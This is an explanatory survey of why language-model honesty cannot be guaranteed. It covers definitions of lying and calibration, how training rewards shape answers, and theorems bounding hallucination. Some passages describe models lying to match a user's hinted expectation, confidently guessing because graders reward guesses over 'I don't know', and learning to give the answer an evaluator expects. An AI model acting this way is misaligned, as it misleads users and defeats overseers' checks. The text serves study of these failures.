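# Why honesty is hard to guarantee in language models: training data, optimisation and architectural limits

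## What honesty means for a language model, and how one is trained

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Companies build assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on these models, and people ask them for facts, advice and software, and increasingly for reports on long tasks the assistants have carried out on their own. Some of the answers are false, either because the network lacks better information or because it has the right answer but outputs a different one. The study of honesty in language models covers both failures and is part of alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

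Developers have found many ways to reduce false answers, but they still cannot guarantee that any given answer will be true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular assistants what the letters PGGB stand for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of the assistants replied that it did not know.

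### Accurate and honest

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra, though many people would guess Sydney. An answer is accurate, or truthful, if it matches the world, whatever the network represents internally. A model is honest if its answers match what it represents as true and how sure it is. An answer can therefore be accurate and honest, accurate but dishonest, inaccurate but honest, or neither accurate nor honest.

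| The model represents | The model answers | Accurate? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | yes | yes |
| Sydney | Sydney | no | yes |
| Canberra | Sydney | no | no (a lie) |
| Sydney | Canberra | yes | no |

A lie is a statement that contradicts what the model represents as true, made as if it were true. A model that answers Sydney has therefore lied if it represents Canberra as Australia's capital, but has made an honest mistake if it represents Sydney as the capital. The bottom row looks odd but is plausible. A model that has learned the wrong capital might still answer Canberra because the user has hinted that they expect that answer. Strictly speaking, this is also a lie, even though the answer is true and would be marked correct in any exam.

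Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, draw a similar boundary. They define an honesty bug as an explicit claim that conflicts with the system's own judgment at the moment of reporting. A model that starts with Sydney as Australia's capital, then reconsiders and answers Canberra, is therefore not being dishonest. A model playing a werewolf in the party game Werewolf can also claim to be a villager without being dishonest, because the rules permit deception.

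Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) drew this distinction for AI systems in *Truthful AI*. They call a system truthful if it states only what is true, honest if it states only what it believes, and undeluded if it believes only what is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. They wanted public standards to target truthfulness because anyone can in principle check a statement against the world. Checking it against a belief requires some way of reading beliefs, and researchers still dispute whether language models have beliefs at all (hence the more cautious word "represents"). They also saw a loophole: if training rewards both honesty and some convenient falsehood, a system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. Unlike the definition above, their definition of a "lie" doesn't depend on belief. They use the word for a false statement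 selected for the speaker's benefit with little or no regard for truth.

Other researchers include self-knowledge in the definition. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) requires a model to recognise what it knows and does not know, and to express what it knows faithfully. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2024) ask that a model answer the questions it knows and admit ignorance on the rest. They judge what a model knows by how often it answers correctly. This is practical, but it cannot distinguish ignorance from lying, because a model that held the right answer and kept giving a wrong one would count as not knowing.

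A hallucination is a plausible false statement made with unwarranted confidence. The PGGB answers are examples. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, separate hallucination from deception because a hallucination reflects a lack of ability and gains the system nothing. Xiao and colleagues likewise do not call a model dishonest for inventing a reference that it judges to be real. The harder cases involve confidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the true date is in autumn. The different answers suggest that the model spread its probability over many dates. If so, stating one date without qualification overstates the model's confidence, even if that date is the most likely one. Friedl, Ward and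 colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use a looser test, which counts an answer as honest if the system considers no other answer more probable. The most likely date would pass that test even if the model expressed no doubt.

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a model states or assigns and how often its answers are right. If a calibrated model assigns a 70% probability to each of a thousand answers, about 700 of them should be correct. A model that knows nothing about someone's birthday can still be perfectly calibrated if it gives each date a one in 365 chance. It should then abstain, meaning it should answer "I don't know" or decline to commit. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports that large models are well calibrated on varied multiple-choice questions but less so on unfamiliar kinds of question. Even when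 a model's internal probabilities reflect uncertainty, its written answer may not express it.

Training a model to abstain when it doesn't know an answer can also make it decline questions it could answer correctly. Yang and colleagues measure both effects by comparing a model before and after training. Their prudence score is, roughly, the share of questions beyond the model's knowledge that it now declines instead of getting wrong. Their over-conservativeness score is the share of questions it used to answer correctly and now declines. The honesty score is the average of prudence and one minus over-conservativeness, so a model scores 50% if it never abstains or if it declines everything.

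### What a guarantee would be

A guarantee is a justified claim about all inputs of a stated kind, or a proven bound on the error rate. The most ambitious guarantee covers every possible input. Evans and colleagues consider perfect truthfulness impossible in practice but think developers may be able to build fully honest systems. Friedl and colleagues agree that honesty is more attainable than truthfulness, because any system with definite beliefs could report its best guess even though no system knows everything about its environment.

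Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy that evaluates a system only by its behaviour is certain to produce an honest one, even if all the feedback during training is correct. For example, suppose a model learns to label computer code as correct or faulty from an engineer's labels, all of which are right. Two policies would then score perfectly in training: giving the correct label, and giving the label the engineer would give. They differ only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to spot, and the training set contains no such code, so the feedback cannot favour either policy. The theorem assumes that the evaluator would err somewhere outside the training data, and that the training method has no bias towards any of the systems that perform equally well. It does not establish how likely training is to fail in this way, and it does not cover methods that inspect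 the network's internals.

A more modest guarantee would cover a bounded domain. A developer could ask a model for the capital of each of the 193 member states of the United Nations and check every answer. If the software always returns the same output for the same input, this establishes how the model will answer those 193 prompts. But even a small domain of facts has an enormous number of possible inputs, and the check doesn't show how the model would answer the same questions in Welsh, with a typing error, or at the end of a long conversation in which the user has insisted that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

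The remaining possibility is a bound on the error rate, say at most one false answer in a thousand over questions from a stated source. Statistics can supply something close to this. If a model correctly answers 3,000 questions drawn at random from the source, the tester can claim the bound with 95% confidence, because a model with a true error rate of one in a thousand would do that only about 5% of the time (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). The claim holds only for that source of questions and that version of the model. A bound proven from theory would need no sample, but it would have to be an upper bound, and the theorems of Kalai and colleagues give lower bounds on the error rate of certain models.

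A benchmark score is weaker than any of these. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. It covers a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and it covers a whole domain only if the domain contains nothing beyond those questions. It bounds an error rate only if its questions are a random sample of what users will ask, and designers usually choose questions by hand or for difficulty. Many benchmarks also compare answers only with the truth, so they measure accuracy. The MASK benchmark of Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) instead compares a model's statements under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. Xiao and colleagues add that a test which detects no dishonesty does not show that there was none, since the evidence about the model's judgment may be incomplete.

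Any guarantee of honesty must also require the model to answer some questions. A system that makes no statements is useless, but it is both truthful and honest as Evans and colleagues define those terms.

### How developers build a model

Nearly every current language model is a transformer, a type of neural network that works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention lets every position draw information from earlier positions, giving more weight to some than to others, and a further step processes each position separately. The number of layers is fixed, so the network performs the same limited number of steps in sequence for each token, however hard the question. It then produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks either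 the highest-scoring token or a random one, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be chosen, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer, allows more steps in sequence, because each new token requires another pass through the layers and each pass can use the text produced so far.

Choosing tokens by lottery makes it harder to judge whether a model is honest. If the scores give Canberra 90% and Sydney 10%, about one run in ten will answer Sydney even though the network gave Canberra the higher score. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, warns against reading such an output as a preference for the falsehood. He also describes a game in which a user asks a model to pick a secret number and reply only "DONE". Suppose the software takes the top-scoring token at every step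 until the user asks for the number, and draws by lottery only then. The network's state is identical in every run up to that last reply, yet the numbers it gives can differ, so no particular number was fixed beforehand for the answer to match.

Training begins with pretraining. Developers collect a very large body of text and adjust the network's parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so that it predicts each token from the ones before it. The quantity that they minimise is the cross-entropy loss,

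$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token that actually came next and $p$ is the probability that the network gave it. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. But "correct" means only that the text continued that way. Imagine that nine documents in ten give Australia's capital as Canberra and the tenth gives Sydney. A network that assigns 90% to Canberra has an average loss of about 0.33 on that token. One that assigns 99% is closer to the truth and pays more, about 0.47, because the tenth document punishes it heavily. The minimum lies exactly at the proportions in the text. This is why pretraining tends to produce calibration, a link that Kalai and colleagues also draw, and why the calibration is in the first place to the text and only through the text to the world.

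Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents but does not consistently answer questions. The later stages, together called post-training, turn it into an assistant. Developers usually start by fine-tuning the model on prompts paired with the replies they want, typically using the same loss as in pretraining. These examples can teach the model to abstain from answering as well as teach it facts. Yang and colleagues took 8,000 trivia questions and sampled several answers to each from the model they were training. If the model was right often enough, they used one of its correct answers as the example. Otherwise, they used an apology for being unable to answer. After fine-tuning, the model declined far more of the questions that it would otherwise have got wrong.

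Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgments of answers instead of example answers. The model writes two or more answers to a prompt, and a person picks the one they prefer. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, and the gap between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person prefers one to the other. Finally, developers adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The procedure rewards answers that people are likely to prefer, so a rater who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia will push the model towards that answer, and a rater who likes decisive answers will push it away from "I'm not sure".

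In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program replaces the rater. It compares a final number with an answer key, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and typically gives one point for a pass and zero for a failure. This removes the rater's mistaken beliefs from training, but it works only where a program can check the result. The program commonly checks only the final output, so a chain of thought that reaches the right number by bad reasoning still gets the full point. If "I don't know" scores zero, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of success scores a tenth of a point more on average.

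### Three causes and the evidence about them

Each part of this process can make a model inaccurate or dishonest. The training text contains errors and leaves out most facts. The rewards depend on what raters prefer or what programs can check. The transformer is limited in what it can compute in a fixed number of layers and in what it can report about its own workings. Chen and colleagues count imitation of the training data and badly specified rewards among the sources of deception. The architecture matters at least as much as these do for plain error.

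Researchers have studied these causes in several ways. A proof shows what must happen to every model that meets its assumptions. Controlled training experiments, which vary the text or the reward and hold the rest steady, can show that the change caused a difference in behaviour. Following one failure through the stages of training can show where it enters and whether later stages remove it. Measurements inside a model can show that the network carried information that its answer contradicted. These measurements often use a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property such as truth from the network's internal activations. Tests and incident reports of released models show that a failure occurs in systems people use, and the tests also measure how often it occurs under the conditions the testers chose.

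## Proofs that learning from text leaves errors

A model that learns from false text will repeat some of the falsehoods, so cleaning the text would help. But even if every sentence in the training data were true, a base model that predicts text well would still state falsehoods about some kinds of fact. Two related theorems give a minimum rate for these errors.

### Estimating what the text leaves out

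Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. People write many sentences like this, so a good text predictor must give them a fair amount of probability. This is useful when a phone keyboard suggests "sandwich" after "tuna". But when software uses the same probabilities to write new text, nearly every sentence of this kind will be false, because most combinations of a person, a meal, a place and a day never happened. Kalai and Vempala call such facts arbitrary, since their truth can't be determined from the rest of the text. Systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523, follow from a rule that a model could learn from other examples.

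How often a model errs on arbitrary facts depends on how many of them the text leaves out. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this from the text alone, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a text mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's eight times, and those of two other people once each. Someone who had read only nine of these mentions would find the person in the tenth new only if it was one of the two singletons, the facts that appear exactly once. Someone who has read all ten should therefore expect about two in ten further mentions to concern a new person. The number of singletons divided by the number of mentions is the singleton rate, here 20%. For large samples, the error of this Good-Turing estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

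Kalai and Vempala connect this estimate to hallucination in a setting that favours the model. The documents are independent samples from a source that never changes, each contains at most one arbitrary fact, all the facts are true, and there is no prompt to lead the model astray. For any training method, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{singleton rate} - \text{miscalibration} - 300\,\frac{|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}},$$

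where $n$ is the number of documents. The reasoning is fairly simple. A calibrated model gives statements absent from its training text about as much probability, in total, as they have in the source. It has no way to tell which of these statements are true, and the false ones far outnumber the true ones, so almost all of that probability goes to falsehoods. The proof needs the true facts to be scarce among the possible ones, and it needs every unseen statement to be equally likely, on average, to be true.

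The theorem's errors concern facts that the text never mentioned. Singletons only indicate how many such facts there are, so the theorem doesn't imply that models forget facts they have seen once. To show this, Kalai and Vempala describe an algorithm that memorises every fact in its training data and outputs a random unseen statement at a rate equal to the singleton rate. It is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates no more often than the singleton rate, so nobody can prove a much higher minimum for all calibrated models.

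The factor of 300 weakens the bound when there are few false possibilities for each true one. It hardly matters for sentences about lunch, which can be false in a vast number of ways, but each person has one true birthday and only 364 false ones. Since 300/364 is 0.82, the bound gives no information about birthdays unless the singleton rate exceeds 82%.

### From writing statements to classifying them

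Kalai and colleagues later removed this weakness with a more general argument, which also covers prompts, abstentions and errors other than invented facts. They compare writing valid statements with recognising them. For example, a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will also write false ones.

To make this precise, they divide the plausible statements into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. Half the items in an imaginary test are valid statements, with the same frequencies as in the training source, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can take this test. If the model gives a statement a probability above $1/|E|$, the tester marks it as valid, and otherwise as an error. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ ("is it valid?") be the share of items that this procedure misclassifies, and let $\text{err}$ be the probability that the model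 writes an error when it generates text. Then, for any model and any error-free source,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta, \qquad \delta = |\hat p(T) - p(T)|.$$

Here $T$ is the set of statements above the threshold, $\hat p(T)$ is the total probability the model gives them, and $p(T)$ is their total probability in the source. So $\delta$ measures miscalibration only at that threshold. The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many more wrong statements than right ones.

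The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. A false statement above the threshold makes up more than $1/|E|$ of the model's output but only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate. Suppose true statements below the threshold make up 30% of the source. They add 15 percentage points to the misclassification rate. If $\delta$ is zero, the model must also place 30% of its output below the threshold. Valid statements can make up very little of that, at most $1/|E|$ each and $|V|/|E|$ altogether, so the rest is errors.

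To see how the terms interact, suppose the source always gives one person's correct birthday and "I don't know" also counts as valid. Then $|V|/|E|$ is 2/364.

| What the model does | Misclassification rate | δ | Lower bound on error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives all 365 dates equal probability | 0.5 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| Always gives the right date | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| Always answers "I don't know" | 0.5 | 1 | none | 0 |
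| Always gives the same wrong date | 0.501 | 1 | none | 1 |

The bound is almost exact for the model that spreads its probability evenly. A model that always abstains avoids every error, but its output is nothing like the source, so its $\delta$ is at its maximum. The model in the bottom row has the same $\delta$ and is always wrong. A model that lacks the information has to be miscalibrated to avoid errors, but being miscalibrated doesn't ensure that it avoids them.

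### Why training pushes δ towards zero

The theorem would matter little if base models typically had a large $\delta$. Kalai and colleagues argue that they don't, because the cross-entropy loss penalises it. Suppose that statements above the threshold make up 50% of the source but only 30% of the model's output, so $\delta$ is 0.2. Now multiply the model's probability for each of these statements by a factor $s$, and rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to one. The expected loss changes by

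$$-\,p(T)\ln s + \ln\bigl(1 + (s-1)\,\hat p(T)\bigr).$$

At $s = 1$ the slope of this expression is $\hat p(T) - p(T)$, whose size is $\delta$. So whenever $\delta$ is not zero, a simple adjustment would improve the model's predictions. In the example, a factor of 7/3 raises the 30% to 50% and cuts the loss by about 0.09. A network flexible enough to make such an adjustment can reach a minimum of the loss only when $\delta$ is zero.

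The loss in this argument is the average over the whole source, including text the model has never seen. A program that only recites its training documents never makes an error if those documents are all true. But it gives zero probability to any true statement outside them, so its loss on new text is infinite, and its $\delta$ is the share of the source that the sample missed. The program avoids errors by failing at the purpose of pretraining, which is to predict new text.

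A $\delta$ of zero is also a modest requirement, because a model can meet it without learning anything by giving every plausible statement the same probability. Kalai and colleagues compare it to requiring that a weather forecaster's average forecast match the average frequency of rain. They point out that an auditor could estimate $\delta$ by comparing how often real text and the model's text exceed the threshold. This is easy for birthdays in a fixed format, where the number of plausible errors, $|E|$, is 364. For open-ended prose, the auditor would first have to count the plausible errors, which seems infeasible.

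### Birthdays, with numbers

To get a number out of the theorem, one has to know how badly a model would do on the classification test. Kalai and colleagues work this out for an idealised kind of arbitrary fact. Each prompt, such as a question about someone's birthday, has one correct answer, which chance picks uniformly from a fixed set and independently of all the other answers. The training text sometimes gives the answer and sometimes abstains, but is never wrong. With $N$ training examples and a singleton rate $\text{sr}$ (the number of prompts that the text answers exactly once, divided by $N$), any training method produces a model for which, with a probability of at least 99%,

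$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta,$$

where $\min|E|$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any prompt has. The preprint and the version in *Nature* give the same formula.

The trained model cannot depend on a birthday that the text never gave, so the central step of the proof is to treat that date as if it were picked at random after training. By then the threshold has already sorted all 365 dates into "valid" and "error", and on average the sorting does no better than a coin flip. The misclassification rate for unseen people is therefore about one half, so they add about half of their total probability to the overall misclassification rate. Doubling that contribution gives their total probability, which the singleton rate estimates.

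Take a singleton rate of 0.2, 364 wrong dates and a $\delta$ of zero. With a million training examples about birthdays, the bound is

$$0.2 - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln 10^6}{1000} \approx 0.2 - 0.005 - 0.118 \approx 0.08.$$

With 100 million examples, the sampling term falls to about 0.015 and the bound rises to about 0.18. With 1,000 examples, the sampling term alone is about 2.4, so the bound is negative and gives no information. In this example, the bound becomes positive only at around 330,000 examples. The sampling term is subtracted so that the bound holds with 99% probability for every training method, and with little data it is larger than the singleton rate. A smaller bound therefore doesn't mean that models with less data make fewer errors.

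Kalai and colleagues also prove that an efficient algorithm can achieve a $\delta$ of zero and, with the same 99% probability, an error rate of at most

$$\text{sr} - \frac{\text{sr}}{\max|E| + 1} + \frac{13}{\sqrt N}.$$

With 100 million examples this comes to about 0.201, so the lowest error rate a calibrated model can reach in this setting is between roughly 18% and 20%. A guarantee needs a proven upper bound on the error rate, and this is one. But it applies to a program that looks up memorised answers and picks a random date for everyone else, and there is no equivalent bound for a neural network.

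Adding "I don't know" to the training text achieves little in this setting. Suppose the text gives a date nine times out of ten and "I don't know" once, regardless of the person. A calibrated model will reproduce those proportions, even for people whose dates it hasn't learned. It learns how often writers abstain, which does little to help it decide when to abstain.

The 20% figure depends on the theorem's assumption that users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them. The model will be wrong less often if they mostly ask about Einstein, and far more often if they ask about their neighbours.

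### Valid output and the full range of it

These theorems apply because a calibrated model must give some probability to facts it has never seen. Researchers have separately studied, without using probabilities, whether any learner can avoid invalid output and still cover all valid output.

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) models language generation as a game. A "language" is any infinite set of strings. An adversary secretly picks one language from a list of candidates, which may be infinite, and reveals its strings one at a time so that each eventually appears. After every step the algorithm must output a new string, and it is never told whether that string belongs to the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct an algorithm that, for any list of candidates, outputs only strings in the language from some point on. *Exploring Facets of Language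 Generation in the Limit* (2024) notes that they also have a method for finite lists that needs only a fixed number of distinct examples, determined by the list alone. The general result is surprising because Mark Gold had shown in 1967 that no algorithm can always identify the adversary's language, even for quite simple lists.

The algorithm succeeds by narrowing its output. Suppose one candidate language contains all whole numbers, positive and negative, and each of the others contains every number from some starting point upwards. The adversary has revealed −5, 3 and 12. Every candidate that fits contains all the numbers above −5, but −6 is invalid if the language starts at −5. An algorithm that never goes below the smallest number revealed so far will never output anything invalid, but if the language contains all whole numbers, it will always leave out infinitely many of them.

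More examples do not solve the problem. The adversary can reveal numbers from −5 upwards until the algorithm settles on exactly that range, then reveal −6 and wait until it settles on the wider range, and so on. The adversary eventually reveals every whole number, but the algorithm's range is too narrow again and again.

*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes the algorithm for general lists. It keeps a sequence of candidates that fit the examples, each contained in the one before, and generates from one far down the sequence. After enough examples, the true language is in the sequence and every later candidate lies inside it, so the output is valid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare the early stage, when the range is still too wide, to hallucination, and the later stage to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a narrow part of what it should. They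 left open whether every algorithm has to make this trade-off between the two.

In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) studied models that learn from random samples instead of examples chosen by an adversary, and set two requirements. As the number of samples grows, the probability that the model can produce anything invalid must go to zero, and the probability that it can produce every unseen valid string must go to one. Either requirement alone can be easy to meet. For example, a model that only outputs one true sentence never says anything false. But they proved that for most collections of candidate languages, a large class of models, including those that predict the next token, cannot meet both requirements.

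This result has limited bearing on real models because it concerns what a model can output at all, however rarely. One invalid string with a probability of one in a trillion counts as a failure. Language models commonly give every string some probability, and Kalai and Vempala point out that any such model will hallucinate occasionally. They regard the rate of hallucination as the important question, which the trade-off theorem doesn't address. The theorem does show that the conflict arises because the learner receives only valid examples, so it isn't peculiar to cross-entropy or calibration. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that if the learner also receives invalid strings labelled as such, it can meet both requirements for any countable collection (one that could be written out as a list). They suggest that feedback in post-training could play this role. For arbitrary facts, though, such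 feedback teaches a model little about the right answer, because marking one date as wrong leaves 364 others possible.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Real facts are rarely as patternless as the ones in the theorem. Someone called Noel is probably more likely than most people to have been born in December, and Kalai and Vempala accept that models might hallucinate less about people who eat the same lunch every day. When the text contains clues to an unseen answer, the coin-flip step in the proof fails and the minimum error rate falls, though not necessarily by much. If a clue narrowed a birthday to two equally likely dates, a model that reproduced those odds would still be wrong half the time. The bound also depends on the number of possible answers. A true-or-false question has only one wrong answer, so the term $2/\min|E|$ equals 2 and the bound gives no information.

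The assumption that each fact has only one wording is harder to judge. It holds for a date in a fixed format, but in ordinary prose the same birthday can be stated in many ways. The probability of the true statement is then split among its wordings, and a threshold on individual strings may separate common phrasings from rare ones instead of true statements from false ones. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucination when a fact has many wordings, but they do not prove it. Kalai and Vempala's earlier theorem allows many wordings because it defines calibration over facts instead of strings, but they acknowledge that this kind of calibration may be impossible to measure in practice. Testers usually measure calibration on multiple-choice questions, where the model assigns probabilities to a few letters, and good calibration there is only indirect evidence about $\delta$.

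Most of the remaining idealisations make the model's task easier than it is in practice. Real text contains mistakes, and real users ask questions unlike anything in the training data, so Kalai and colleagues expect actual error rates to exceed their bounds. Kalai and Vempala are more cautious, conceding that models might hallucinate less than their theorem predicts because real documents contain several facts each, or because of some other departure from its assumptions. Experiments that vary the singleton rate can test the prediction directly.

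Collecting more text won't necessarily lower the singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, a constant share of items appears exactly once however large the sample grows, and that developers remove duplicates from their training data. Minutes of public meetings, for instance, contain many details that appear nowhere else.

### Repeated facts, rules and post-training

The bounds do not imply errors about facts that the training text repeats often. Countries' capitals appear so often that their singleton rate is practically zero, and models rarely get them wrong. There is also no statistical reason for errors in arithmetic, since a model can learn the rule from other examples. When models do fail at such tasks, the failure must have another cause, such as limits on what a transformer can compute.

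References to most books and articles appear in several places, such as journals, indexes and personal websites, because authors want people to find their work. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, and a court fined lawyers $5,000 after they submitted legal research citing nonexistent cases. The theorems allow for this because they give only a minimum hallucination rate. Kalai and Vempala suspect that networks lack the capacity to store every reference along with everything else. If so, a database built from the same training text would prevent many of these errors, though it could not supply facts missing from that text, such as a person's birthday.

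Post-training no longer rewards a model for matching the text, so the theorems don't make hallucination inevitable for the resulting assistant. Kalai and colleagues observe that it would be easy to build a system that never hallucinates by giving it a calculator and a list of questions with known answers, and having it reply "I don't know" to everything else. By their bound, such a system must have a large $\delta$. In the example with 100 million birthday mentions, a model that made no errors would need a $\delta$ of at least 0.18. Vempala, who worked on both theorems, said in a December 2025 talk that he saw no reason in principle why post-training could not reduce the hallucination rate to zero.

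$\delta$ measures how far the model's output departs from the training text, not whether the model is right as often as its stated confidence implies, so a large $\delta$ would not make such a model dishonest. A model that declined to give any birthday it had never seen would match the text poorly, because the text usually gives a date, but it would be reporting its own ignorance correctly. A base model that makes up a birthday has not lied either, because it represents no other date as the true one. Kalai and Vempala do use the word "lie" for statements that conflict with the training data, but their theorem limits accuracy. Whether an assistant learns to abstain in such cases depends on the rewards in post-training, and many graders give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong date.

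## Proofs about what a transformer can compute

A model may be unable to work out an answer even when the prompt contains every relevant fact or the answer follows from a rule. Two groups of proofs deal with such failures. One covers every system that a computer can run. The other covers transformers and depends on how attention and layers work.

### A truth that contradicts every model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) starts from a list of models and a list of all possible questions. Both lists can be infinite, as long as a program can print them in order. Here are the first three entries of each, with answers invented for illustration.

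| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | yes | no |
| Model 3 | no | no | no |
| Constructed truth | no | no | yes |

The bottom row reverses the answers on the diagonal: Model 1's answer to Question 1, Model 2's answer to Question 2, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong. Adding models doesn't help, because each new model is paired with a new question. The list can also include every stage of every model's training, so more training doesn't help either. The constructed truth is computable. To find the true answer to Question 50, a program runs Model 50 on it and returns a different answer.

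A small change to this argument gives every model infinitely many errors. If the true answer to each question differs from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list, Model 5 is wrong about Question 5 and every later question. This requires more than two possible answers, which text allows. Xu and colleagues also show that for any training procedure there is a computable truth it never fully learns, however many examples it receives. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable in the real world, regardless of architecture, data or prompts, and that a model cannot eliminate its own hallucinations by checking its work.

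The proof supports a weaker conclusion, because "truth" here means any computable function from questions to answers, and the proof constructs one using the models' own answers. The answer to an ordinary factual question, such as what the capital of Australia is, doesn't depend on what models say. For a single finished model the result is almost trivial, since "something other than what this model outputs" is a computable function. A few real questions do have answers that depend on the model's output. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking a model for a grammatical sentence that it is incapable of generating. A simpler case is "Will you answer no to this question?", which no system can answer correctly if it has to say yes or no.

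Problems that are hard for every computer are a more serious limit. Xu and colleagues give the example of listing all strings of a given length made from two letters. The rule is easy, but there are over a million strings of length 20, and each extra letter doubles the number. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) adds the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. If a model were wrong about only finitely many programs, adding a table of exceptions would turn it into the algorithm that Turing ruled out. So any model that has to answer yes or no must be wrong about infinitely many programs.

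### Abstention, rare errors and coverage

Kalai and colleagues describe a system that has a list of known answers, a calculator, and "I don't know" for everything else. It seems to contradict the claim by Xu and colleagues that hallucination is inevitable, mostly because the two groups define hallucination differently. Xu and colleagues count any output other than the true answer as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know". They accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but say that a model which answers any question outside its training data will hallucinate in some "formal world", meaning under some possible assignment of true answers. The calculator's answer to 3 + 8 is wrong only in a world where the sum isn't 11, so the theorem gives no reason to expect errors from this system in the actual world.

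Infinitely many possible errors can still have a small total probability. If someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, infinitely many outcomes involve more than 20 tosses, but their total probability is less than one in a million. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models. It proves that a training method can push the probability of hallucination below any chosen level, whatever the true answers are. The method needs enough examples, all correct and drawn from the same source as users' questions.

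This is a guarantee about the error rate, but the method in the proof is a program called Rote Memorizer. It stores the answers to all the questions in its training data that are shorter than some length, and returns an empty string for everything else. To work, it must have seen nearly every short string that users might enter. With an alphabet of 27 characters, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of just 20 characters, and most questions are longer than that. With that much training data, nearly every question users ask would already have appeared, so the singleton rate would also be close to zero. Suzuki and colleagues show that no method can do much better in the worst case without assumptions about the structure of language. They conclude that when hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the limit shown by the diagonal argument. That seems right,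 though it doesn't make a reliable model easier to build.

*Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) applies a classical result about formal theories to show a limit on how much a system can answer if it abstains to avoid errors. In standard arithmetic, with addition and multiplication, some statements are provable, some are refutable, and some are neither. Logicians have proved that no program can always stop and answer yes to every provable statement and no to every refutable one, even if it is free to answer or abstain on the rest. A system that always stops and never gives a wrong answer must therefore abstain on some statements that the theory proves or refutes.

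A program can search for a proof and a refutation of a statement at the same time, and answer as soon as it finds either. It will eventually settle every statement that the theory can prove or refute, but it will run forever on the others. No program can always recognise, after a finite time, that it should give up and answer "I don't know".

This limit doesn't apply to every domain. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is decidable, meaning a program can answer every question about it correctly. But Xu and colleagues list it among the problems that cause hallucination, because the time needed to decide a statement grows doubly exponentially with its length. Imamura claims no new theorem of computability theory, and notes that his result doesn't estimate how often real models hallucinate.

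### Combining two facts in one layer

The limits on transformers involve much simpler questions. Suppose a prompt lists many people's mothers, then each mother's profession, and ends by asking for the profession of John's mother. The answer requires two lookups, and the second uses the result of the first. Mathematicians call this function composition. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proves that a single transformer layer cannot do it reliably if the lists are long enough.

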